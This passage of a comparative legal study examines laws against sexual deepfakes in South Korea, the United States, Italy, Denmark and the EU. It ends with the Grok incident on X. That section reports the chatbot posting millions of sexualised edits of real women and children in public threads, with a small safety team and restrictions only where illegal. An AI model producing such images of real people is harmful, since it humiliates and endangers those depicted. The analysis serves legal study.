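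Deterrence is probably weakest among the young, who made up nearly half of those police caught in the 2025 crackdown. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said many treated the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise the offence was serious. Suspects have reason to claim ignorance, and Baek and Park cite a survey suggesting that most students know it is a crime. Korean criminal law also does not punish children under 14. In July 2026 police identified eight boys at one middle school who had made and shared fakes of ten girls, according to Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작* (2026). They sent four to prosecutors and the other four, who were under 14, to the juvenile court.

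A heavier maximum sentence also matters little if offenders expect to stay anonymous. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58% of them. When a foreign site refuses to remove a video, the regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block it, but the video stays online for viewers elsewhere. Cho wants Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. Korea was invited to join in 2023 but has not done so.

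## United States: the Take It Down Act and the older offences beside it

The United States Congress made sexual deepfakes a crime in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, five years after South Korea did. Before the Act, federal prosecutors could charge a man who used fakes to torment women he knew, but they had few charges to bring against a stranger who turned a woman's picture into pornography for an online audience.

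### Fakes as a form of stalking

James Florence, of Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women online between 2008 and 2024. He knew them personally, and two were minors when he started. According to the Justice Department, he broke into their accounts and used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate and abuse them. He shared thousands of fake explicit images with the women's personal details and urged strangers to contact them. The department alleged that he also used generative AI to make pornographic pictures of them and programmed chatbots to converse with strangers on social media. Its *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) lists seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. He admitted them all, and a judge sentenced him to nine years.

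The federal stalking statute makes it a crime to use the internet, with intent to harass or intimidate someone, for a course of conduct that causes or could reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Each count normally carries up to five years in prison. Because the statute does not mention images, applying it to a fake nude does not require deciding whether the image counts as a picture of the woman it shows.

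But, as with harassment in England, posting a single fake once is probably not enough. Intent is the bigger obstacle, because someone who makes fakes of an actress for other forum members may hope that she never sees them.

State law was the obvious alternative, since nearly every state made it a crime in the 2010s to share private sexual pictures without consent. But many of these offences were written for genuine images of the victim's own body, so a defendant could argue, as the Ontario husband did, that the body was somebody else's.

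### What counts as a "digital forgery"

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Public Law 119-12, became law on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. The Act uses the term "digital forgery" for a deepfake, which it defines as an intimate picture of an identifiable person made with software, AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means". The person may be identifiable by face, likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark. The definition covers both altered photographs and likenesses generated from scratch. As in Canada, naming AI probably adds nothing, because the general words already include it.

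The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 law that lets people sue over leaked pictures. Roughly, the picture must show exposed genitals, a woman's exposed nipple or explicit sexual activity. A fake of a woman in a bikini therefore falls outside the Act, though Canada's "nearly nude" wording might cover it.

The picture must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. This sounds stricter than Canada's test, which requires only that the fake is likely to be mistaken for a recording. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, one victim in the case that led to the first conviction could tell that the videos and images were wrong because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body did not resemble hers. They might still have met the American test, because a reasonable stranger would not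 know her body. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide how realistic a fake must be.

Captions are another difficulty. The Act does not mention them, and its phrase "viewed as a whole" lets the defence argue that a picture marked "AI-generated" is easy to distinguish from a real one.

### What the prosecution has to prove

If the person pictured is an adult, the defendant must have used an online service to knowingly publish the forgery, and the prosecution must also show that:

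- she did not consent to publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture does not concern a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or publication did cause her psychological, financial or reputational harm.

Consent to making a picture is not consent to publishing it. The Act's harm condition falls between the English offence of 2015, which required intent to cause distress, and the basic offence that replaced it, which requires only a lack of consent. A man who says he was joking has no defence if the woman suffered. But if she never learns of the picture, prosecutors have to prove intent to harm her, or damage to her reputation among people who saw it.

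The condition about voluntary exposure suits genuine pictures better than fakes. Congress used the same words in the parallel offence on genuine images, where they exclude a photograph of somebody who chose to undress in public, but a fake shows something that never happened. If the victim is an adult performer, the defence may argue that she has exposed the same parts of her body commercially, which would give the weakest protection to the people whose pictures are easiest to misuse.

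When the victim is under 18, the prosecution must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. It need not prove harm or lack of consent. The offence excludes anything that already counts as child pornography or as an obscene depiction of child sexual abuse under older laws, which carry much longer sentences. The offence therefore mainly covers nude pictures of minors that are not sexual enough for those laws.

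Threatening to publish is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| | Publishing, adult victim | Publishing, victim under 18 | Threat, adult victim | Threat, victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine image | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years | 18 months | 30 months |

A court must also order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and to forfeit any proceeds and any personal property they used for the crime.

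The Act punishes publishing an intimate image but not making one. A man who generates a nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone commits no offence under it, nor does a man who asks a stranger to make the picture. England and South Korea punish making such images, and England also punishes requesting them. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending an image privately to one friend counts.

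### The first conviction

From December 2024 until June 2025, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, sent threats and nude images, some real and some AI-generated, to at least six women. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he sent pornographic fakes of one woman to her co-workers and demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos and posted some of his images on a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

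Beck reports that Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend to one of the women while he was sending her the messages. Police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, questioned him within two days of her complaint, and he confessed. They arrested him for a municipal offence, and he was ordered to keep away from her. Three months later he began writing to her colleagues. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, notes that the early charges were all misdemeanours and that Ohio still had no law specifically on deepfakes.

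Strahler pleaded guilty in federal court on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The forgery count, which falls under the new Act, can account for at most two of those years, although headlines credited the Act. That count could cover only what he published after 19 May 2025, in the last weeks of his campaign. Producing obscene images of children carries five to twenty years under the 2003 statute, so he would probably have received a similar sentence without the Act.

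The charges against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez show more clearly what the Act added. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* reports that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn accused each of them in May 2026 of posting deepfake albums on a pornography website. Shannon's alleged albums showed about 90 women and drew millions of views. Hernandez's showed about 50, some of whom were not public figures, and Beck mentions one album that began with graduation pictures from a yearbook. Nobody has accused either man of contacting the women, so a stalking charge would have been difficult. Each faces up to two years in prison, and the outcome of both cases is unknown.

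The Act also gives prosecutors a basis for seizing websites. In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of nude fakes of actresses, politicians, journalists and other famous women, after a federal judge found probable cause that people were using the domains to break the Act. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* says Italian police had reported the site and American investigators shared evidence with France through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. French police arrested a man in Nice. Seizing a domain lets the government take down a whole collection without first identifying the uploaders, though the files may return under another domain name.

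Beck thinks the Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders but doubts that it will prevent isolated cases. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) also reported that experts warn these prosecutions are becoming harder.

### Removal within 48 hours

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the rest of the Act, which concerns platforms. The agency already had some power in this area. In 2018 it sued EMP Media, alleging that publishing people's intimate images and personal details without consent broke the general ban on unfair business practices. That approach required a separate lawsuit over each site's conduct. The new Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests.

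The Act's removal duty covers services open to the public that mainly carry material from their users, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The person pictured, or someone she has authorised, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". England's duty extends to copies that are substantially the same, so a cropped repost that platforms must remove in England may need a new request in the United States.

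The Act's removal provisions refer only to an "intimate visual depiction" and never mention digital forgeries. They should still cover forgeries, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC also considers that distributing intimate images without consent can include images made with AI. But Congress could easily have used both terms here, as it did elsewhere in the Act.

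A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. Enforcement so far has consisted of letters, and no lawsuit or fine under the Act has been reported. According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an explainer from a privacy professionals' association, at least 15 companies received warnings before the deadline. On 20 May 2026 the FTC (2026) wrote to a dozen websites that appeared to have no removal process and asked each to contact the agency within 48 hours. The FTC was still inviting complaints in September through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

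### The objection that platforms will delete too much

Few critics of the Act defend the images. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that sexual images shared without consent do serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

A platform that wrongly refuses a request risks a penalty, while one that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is immune. The argument is that most platforms, with only 48 hours to check a claim, will therefore delete. The person who posted the picture has no right under the Act to reply or appeal, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request. American copyright law's system of removal notices provides for both, although neither works very well. English platforms may reject a request if they think the image does not meet the definition.

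The removal duty is also broader than the crime. Publishing a picture is not an offence if the picture is a matter of public concern, but the removal provisions have no such exception. A politician could ask a platform to remove a genuine picture at the centre of a scandal, and nothing in the text would let the platform refuse on the ground that the picture was newsworthy. Adult performers are also exposed to false requests, because a hostile viewer can claim to act for them.

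Some critics also fear selective enforcement. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. That month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. An agency that answers closely to the president could pursue platforms he dislikes and ignore the rest. The letters of 20 May 2026 went to sites that appeared to have no removal process, so they give little support to this fear, but the critics are worried about harder cases.

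Supporters reply that delay hurts victims most, since others may have copied a fake many times before a platform finishes considering it. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memorandum from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the Act is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as strict scrutiny requires. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* describes the removal duty as empowering victims. Supporters can add that anyone making a false request must sign it, and that "reasonably comply" should protect a platform that made a careful mistake. That protection is limited, because deletion remains the safer choice for a platform that doesn't want to test the meaning of "reasonably".

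The critics have the stronger argument about the drafting. Congress could have let the uploader dispute a removal request while the picture stayed offline, which would have done victims very little harm. The amount of lawful material platforms are deleting is unknown, and the Act does not require them to publish figures.

The criminal offence is on firmer constitutional ground. By 2020 the supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota had upheld state bans on sharing genuine intimate images, relying mainly on privacy. That reasoning fits a fake less well, and the US Supreme Court held in 2012 that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. But the offence covers only realistic fakes whose publication causes harm or is intended to cause it. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld Jeffrey Anderson's conviction under strict scrutiny because his altered picture had hurt a real girl, and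 a similar argument could be made when the victim is an adult.

Section 230 is the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In a law-journal note, Greeno (2025) concludes that it does not bar enforcement of the Take It Down Act, though enforcement conflicts with some of Section 230's aims. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the Act in court. Strahler's plea avoided the question, and platforms may find compliance cheaper than litigation. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. Masnick, who edits Techdirt, considers the ban badly overbroad.

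### The states

Before Congress acted, almost every state had at least one law on deepfakes, according to Beck's survey of July 2026. The count includes states with any kind of deepfake law, even one about elections, so it doesn't show how many had laws covering sexual imagery. Ohio still had no specific law in September.

State law matters because federal prosecutors are unlikely to take most cases. The Act grew partly out of an incident in October 2023, when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of 14-year-old Elliston Berry. Federal courts rarely try juveniles, so a similar case today would almost certainly go to local authorities. The Act leaves other laws in place, and states can also act against large sites, as the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, did in September 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the sites used the likenesses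 of 1,200 people.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act does not expressly let a victim sue the person who made or posted the fake. The 2022 law lets victims sue over genuine pictures, but the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) calls its application to forgeries unsettled and thinks the new Act could support either side. Congress created separate crimes for genuine and fake images and did not amend the 2022 law, which suggests that the older claim covers only genuine ones. But Congress also defined a forgery as an "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses, which suggests that the older claim could cover forgeries too.

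The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would settle this in the victim's favour. She could sue anyone who knowingly shared a forgery of her, asked for one and received it, or made or kept one in order to share it. The defendant must have known or recklessly disregarded that she did not consent. She could also sue a maker who never meant to share the picture, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. This would be the first federal liability for making a sexual deepfake of an adult without showing it to anyone.

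The bill keeps the "indistinguishable" test and applies it regardless of any label or context showing that the image is fake. A victim could recover $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. Courts could order the defendant to delete the images and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation, or from turning 18 if that came later.

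A right to sue is of little use against someone who is anonymous or has no money, as the Rotondo case showed in Australia. But it does not depend on a prosecutor's interest, and it involves no removal deadline. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a digital-rights campaign by Fight for the Future, says the bill is specific enough to keep online speech safe from censorship.

The House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act by early December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in both chambers.

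## Denmark, Italy and the European Union: imitating a person as a legal wrong

The Take It Down Act covers only sexual fakes. Italy and Denmark have tried a broader approach, treating the imitation of a person without consent as wrong in itself, whatever the imitation shows. Both countries had identity offences before generative AI. Italy's was of the older kind and was almost useless against sexual deepfakes.

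### Italy's old identity offence

Article 494 of the Italian Criminal Code, which dates from 1930, applies to anyone who misleads another person by impersonating somebody else, or by claiming a false name or status, in order to gain an advantage or cause harm. The maximum sentence is one year. The code places this among the crimes against public trust, so the typical victim is the person deceived. Courts readily applied the article to the internet. In 2007 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, applied it to someone who had opened an email account in another person's name and used it to write to strangers.

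A man who posts a sexual deepfake on a forum under his own nickname is not impersonating the woman in it. He may well intend to harm her, but article 494 applies only if he also deceives someone. It would probably cover him if he posted the picture from an account in her name. The crime would then be the false account, and it would be the same crime if he had posted an ordinary holiday photograph there.

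Italy's intimate-image offence, article 612-ter, was not much better suited to AI-generated images. Parliament added it in 2019 for sexually explicit pictures "destined to remain private". That phrase fits a picture sent to a boyfriend but is hard to apply to one that somebody fabricated in order to post it.

### The 2025 offence

Italy's AI law of September 2025 added article 612-quater to the penal code, and it took effect on 10 October. It punishes anyone who causes a person unjust harm by handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading false images, videos or voices of them without their consent. The material must have been falsified or altered by an AI system and be capable of misleading people about whether it is genuine.

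| | Article 494 | Article 612-quater |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Passing oneself off as someone else, or claiming a false name or status | Spreading a fake image, video or voice without the person's consent |
| Technique | Any | AI systems only |
| Deception | Somebody must actually be misled | The material must be capable of misleading |
| Harm | Intent to harm or to gain an advantage is enough | The person must suffer unjust harm |
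| Prison term | Up to 1 year | 1 to 5 years |

The new offence protects the person imitated, which is the main improvement. She must file a complaint before prosecutors can act, except in certain cases, such as when she is too young to protect herself. The offence covers giving a fake to one acquaintance, which may not count as publishing under the American Act, but it does not cover making a picture and keeping it.

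The offence still requires deception, though in a weaker form, so the defence can argue, as in Canada and the United States, that a nude marked "AI-generated" misleads nobody. The offence is also limited to AI, which leaves out fakes pasted together by hand. Because much ordinary photo software now has AI functions, a trial could depend on which tool the defendant used.

France avoided the first problem by writing two offences in 2024. As the European Commission's IP Helpdesk explains in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the general offence covers AI-generated images or words of a person only if their artificial nature is neither obvious nor expressly mentioned. The separate offence on sexual deepfakes has no such exception, so labelling the image does not protect the person who shares it. This seems the better design. A label prevents most of the harm of a fake speech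 by a politician, which comes from people believing it, but does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude.

### An identity offence without a dupe

Denmark had already dealt with sexual fakes through its identity offence. According to the commentary to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission in 2025, section 264e of the Danish Criminal Code makes it a crime to use someone's name, image or other information to impersonate them improperly. It is also a crime to disclose material, including sexual material, in which such information was used to manipulate their appearance improperly. Nobody has to be deceived, and the offender need not seek any gain. Section 264e also covers producing such sexual material without sharing it, which England did not punish until 2026.

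The offence does not mention AI or computers, so it is technology-neutral. The difficulty is the word "improperly", which leaves room for parody, art and, in some circumstances, purely private use. A Danish court might have to decide whether a man who makes a nude image of his neighbour for his own use has acted improperly.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, and the victim normally has to bring the case herself, although public prosecutors can take it over in certain cases if she asks. Private prosecution is nearly useless to a victim who doesn't know who made the picture.

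### Denmark's proposed right over face and voice

Denmark's newer plan has attracted far more attention, often as a "copyright to your own face". On 26 June 2025 the three governing parties and six others agreed to amend the Copyright Act to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of other people without their consent. The notified draft would do this in a new section 73a, which forbids making available to the public "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's "personal physical characteristics", including appearance, voice and movements. The right would belong to everyone, including foreigners, and would last until 50 years after the end of the year of the person's death. A separate section would protect performers and artists against imitations of their performances.

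An imitation is "realistic" if viewers are likely to confuse it with the real person. The commentary tries to draw the line with examples. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not take a picture outside the section, but turning the person into an alien probably would, and "neon green skin and pink eyes" perhaps would too. A digital portrait in the style of a painting falls outside it. Canadian senators had the same argument about a unicorn horn. The Danish test, which depends on how obvious the departure from reality is, would probably decide most cases sensibly.

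A clearly labelled imitation would not usually be likely to confuse anyone, so section 73a would not normally cover it. This makes the right a poor remedy for much sexual imagery, because the men who post deepfakes on websites devoted to them do not pretend that they are real. Rotondo, who was ordered to pay a civil penalty in Australia, posted on such a site. EU law widens the gap a little, since article 50 of the AI Act requires many of those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, and a publisher who does so would usually fall outside section 73a.

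The draft also exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of the powerful or of society. But the ban still applies if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, reputation or property. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to *Spørgsmål 29*, a question to the minister from the parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget). The objection is serious because good satire of a politician is often realistic and bad for his reputation, so the exception could fail exactly where satirists need it. According to the commentary, courts should weigh free expression against the other interests, and obvious satire will be safe.

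### What a victim could obtain

Under the proposal, breaching section 73a would not be a crime. The imitated person could ask a court to order the imitation's removal and could claim compensation under the ordinary civil rules. She would not have to prove that the sharing was intentional, because the section also applies to careless sharing. Performers would do slightly better, because the draft adds their new right, but not the general one, to the Copyright Act's compensation clause.

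Supporters expect victims to use the right mainly against platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, a platform must act promptly on a sufficiently precise notice of illegal content or risk liability. National law can determine what is illegal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Danish draft as an attempt to give people a legal basis to use these procedures against imitations they never authorised. A woman reporting a picture would have to show only that it is a realistic imitation of her and that she did not consent, whereas under the Criminal Code she would have to persuade a moderator that somebody had manipulated her appearance "improperly".

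The European procedure has no fixed deadline, unlike the 48-hour duties in England and the United States, but it gives more protection to a person whose post is removed. The platform must tell that person why, and larger platforms must also offer an internal complaints system and suspend people who repeatedly send plainly unfounded notices. Critics of the American Act complained that it had none of these safeguards.

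### Why copyright?

Copyright is a property right, and authors normally use it to sell or license their work. A question that the Danish parliament's culture committee put to the minister (Kulturudvalget, 2025) cites the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who called copyright the wrong legal framework for deepfakes. The question points to a paradox, since the bill is meant to stop people sharing imitations, while copyright traditionally helps people share creative work in return for payment. In *Spørgsmål 32* (Kulturudvalget, 2025), Katrine Daugaard, an opposition member, asked whether the government had considered putting the right in privacy legislation instead. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) examines the same choice.

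Under the commentary, the person imitated may transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement, which gives this objection more weight. This is convenient for an actor who licenses a digital double, but a nineteen-year-old who signs a modelling agency's standard contract could give someone else control of realistic copies of her body. A person can normally refuse consent to sexual images on each occasion, and English law treats consent that way. The drafters recognised part of the problem and excluded the general right from collective licences, under which an organisation can license whole categories of material, because personal characteristics are so closely tied to personality.

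The ministry chose copyright because the Copyright Act already governs performances and much of the material from which people make imitations. The claim that the bill would speed up removal is a better argument for it, but that argument supports a civil right in any statute. The Digital Services Act applies to anything that national law makes illegal, so the same section in a privacy statute would trigger the same procedures. Copyright might offer one extra advantage through article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing platforms responsible for protected material that users upload and can oblige them to keep it from coming back. But it is doubtful that article 17 extends to a right that Denmark created on its own.

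The Dutch justice minister, Foort van Oosten, told members of parliament in September 2025 that existing law was sufficient, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet* (2025).

Much of the criticism is less pressing given whom the bill is meant to protect. The commentary focuses on politicians whose words somebody has invented and artists whose voices somebody has copied, and it leaves sexual material mostly to the Criminal Code. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, gave similar examples when she presented the bill on 8 October 2026. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), somebody had turned a photograph of her into a video in which she seemed to speak, and Karsten Hønge, another politician, had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. She accepted that it would be hard to separate satire from abuse, and said the courts would have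 to do it.

The bill missed the 1 July 2026 start date set in the notified draft, and Stampe now hopes the law will take effect at the new year. The European Commission sent comments on the draft in February. The bill still contains the rule on satire and misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It is unclear whether parliament has voted on the bill since October.

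### "Realistic images" of a child

EU directives require member states to change their laws by a deadline, and they usually set a minimum that a country may exceed. Directive 2011/93 does this for CSAM. Its definition includes "realistic images of a child" in sexually explicit conduct, and realistic images of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A 2004 EU measure used the phrase realistic images of a "non-existent child". The 2011 wording dropped "non-existent", so it can cover both a fully synthetic image and an altered photograph of a real girl.

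Spain adopted almost the same words in 2015. In 2023 boys in the town of Almendralejo used an AI app to make nude pictures of girls they knew. In 2024 a juvenile court put fifteen of them on probation for a year for offences that included creating child abuse images. The EU's wording, drafted before modern image generators existed, had therefore covered the obvious case of Situation B, the altered photograph of a real child.

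The directive is less firm on Situation A, the image of an invented child that its maker keeps at home. Under article 5(8), a country may choose not to punish someone who makes realistic images and keeps them, if all these conditions are met:

- he produced them himself and has them solely for his own private use;
- he used no pornographic material showing a real child, or a person who appears to be a child, to produce them;
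- there is no risk that the images will spread.

The exception resembles the one that the Supreme Court of Canada made in *Sharpe*, and it suits people who draw by hand or use 3D software better than those who use an image generator. Researchers have found CSAM in a major training dataset, so a prosecutor could argue that the maker of an AI image had used such material, if only indirectly. The maker would answer that he had used a program and knew nothing about its training. The directive does not settle whether using a model counts as using its training data. The condition about spreading the material is also harder to meet if the generator runs on a company's server.

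In February 2024 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive. The proposed definition would cover images, realistic "reproductions or representations", and instructions for abusing children. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted by 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for a position that would also criminalise the use of AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child abuse crimes. England's new offence on tools for making these images covers much the same conduct. Parliament then had to negotiate the final text with the national governments, and it is unclear whether they have reached agreement.

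### Adults: the 2024 directive

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, is the first EU law to oblige countries to punish people for sharing sexual deepfakes of adults. Under article 5(1)(b), countries must criminalise producing, manipulating or altering material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public through information technology. The person must not have consented, and the conduct must be likely to cause them serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year. The directive also covers threats to publish such material in order to coerce someone. National laws have to comply by 14 June 2027.

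In *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Fedorczyk argues that this is insufficient because the extra conditions may limit victims' access to justice and make the abuse seem less serious than it is. She urges countries to adopt stricter laws. The directive's wording supports her criticism. It does not cover making an image without publishing it, and it probably does not cover sending one to a single friend. The clause on fakes requires "sexually explicit activities", which a nudified picture of a woman standing on a beach may not show. The neighbouring clause does cover pictures of "the intimate parts of a person", but a court could reason, as the Ontario judge did in *NK*, that the parts of an invented body are not hers.

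Fedorczyk also rejects the idea that fake images cause only virtual harm. She describes them as a threat to women in general, who may withdraw from public life online because anybody could turn their pictures into pornography. This threat is an argument for criminal law, which can express society's condemnation in a way that a removal claim cannot, and it explains why few people would want Denmark's civil right to stand alone.

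Italy's article 612-quater sets heavier penalties than the directive requires but may fall short elsewhere. It covers only content made or altered with AI, while the directive covers manipulation by any method. It also requires actual harm, while the directive requires only that harm be likely. Italy will therefore have to amend its law by June 2027 or show that article 612-ter fills the gaps.

Denmark has no such duty because it does not take part in EU criminal-law measures, so neither directive binds it. The Digital Services Act does bind Denmark, and so will the EU's ban on AI systems for sexualised deepfakes, which the European Parliament voted for in June 2026 (Kammer (2026), in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*).

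### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, is an older law that fits many deepfakes fairly well. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as the consent of the person concerned. According to the Danish commentary, an imitation of someone's face or voice can be personal data if they can in practice be identified from it. The imitation need not be realistic, sexual or deceptive, so labelling it as fake makes no difference. A victim can demand deletion, claim compensation or complain to the national data protection authority, which investigates for free and can fine individuals as well as companies. In Denmark a breach can lead to six months in prison.

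The main limit on data protection law here is its exemption for purely personal or household activity. A man who makes a nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone can rely on the exemption, and perhaps so can one who shows it to his brother. He loses it when he posts the picture publicly. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not protect Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about fellow parishioners on her own web page, mentioning that one had hurt her foot. By the same reasoning, data protection law plainly covers a fake nude posted on a public forum.

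The regulation can also reach suppliers, the group hardest to reach under most of the older laws. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind ClothOff, the nudification tool that the Halifax defendant had used, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian order is difficult to enforce.

Fines on private individuals are likely to be small, since they must be proportionate, and the money goes to the state. Authorities also have many other complaints to handle, and they cannot fine someone they cannot identify. Still, a victim in a country whose criminal law has gaps can use the GDPR without waiting for June 2027. The GDPR does not protect the dead, whereas the Danish bill would protect them for 50 years after death.

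## Grok: one incident under many laws

In the last days of 2025, people on the social network X began using the chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, which spread across the network. Grok's maker, xAI, which Elon Musk founded, had bought X in March 2025. Regulators could easily find xAI, unlike the obscure offshore company that owned ClothOff, a nudification tool that Italy's data protection authority had tried to stop a few months earlier.

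### What happened

Around Christmas 2025, X made it easy to edit photographs with Grok. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a short request, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same public thread. The woman who had posted the original often saw the result, and so did her followers.

The estimates of volume differ because researchers counted different things. In a study reported by Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics drew on 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000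 of these showed children. *The New York Times* put sexualised images of women at 1.8 million over nine days.

The estimate of 23,000 scales up from roughly a hundred pictures in the sample, and the campaign group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the pictures would probably not meet a criminal definition. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes too far when it describes the 23,000 as CSAM and calls the figure a minimum. Even a much smaller number would be serious, and nobody disputes that Grok made sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale.

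X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, and the British government complained that this made unlawful images a premium service. Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In mid-January X announced that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

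The last promise made national law more important in practice, because a company that blocks a feature only where it is illegal can leave it available everywhere else. The promise did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK reported an investigation's findings under the headline *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

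### Can a law about people reach the company?

Most intimate-image offences assume a person who wants a particular picture of a particular woman, and the Grok user fits that description well enough. In England, a user who prompted Grok in early January could argue that he had only requested a fake, which did not become a crime until 6 February. A prosecutor could reply that he had also shared it, because he knew Grok would post the image publicly.

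Criminal law is harder to apply to xAI, because nobody there chose the victim or, in most cases, saw the picture. Companies can commit crimes, but a prosecutor normally has to show that somebody senior had the guilty state of mind, and general knowledge that customers misuse a product is usually not enough. On this view, xAI is in the same position as a firm that sells photo-editing software.

The comparison is limited because a software firm doesn't see what its customers do at home, while xAI ran the generator on its own computers, received every request and could refuse any of them. On X, an account the company controlled also published the images. After the first week of January, xAI could hardly claim not to know what people were asking for. But most of the offences require intent or knowledge about a particular image, and these facts fall short of that.

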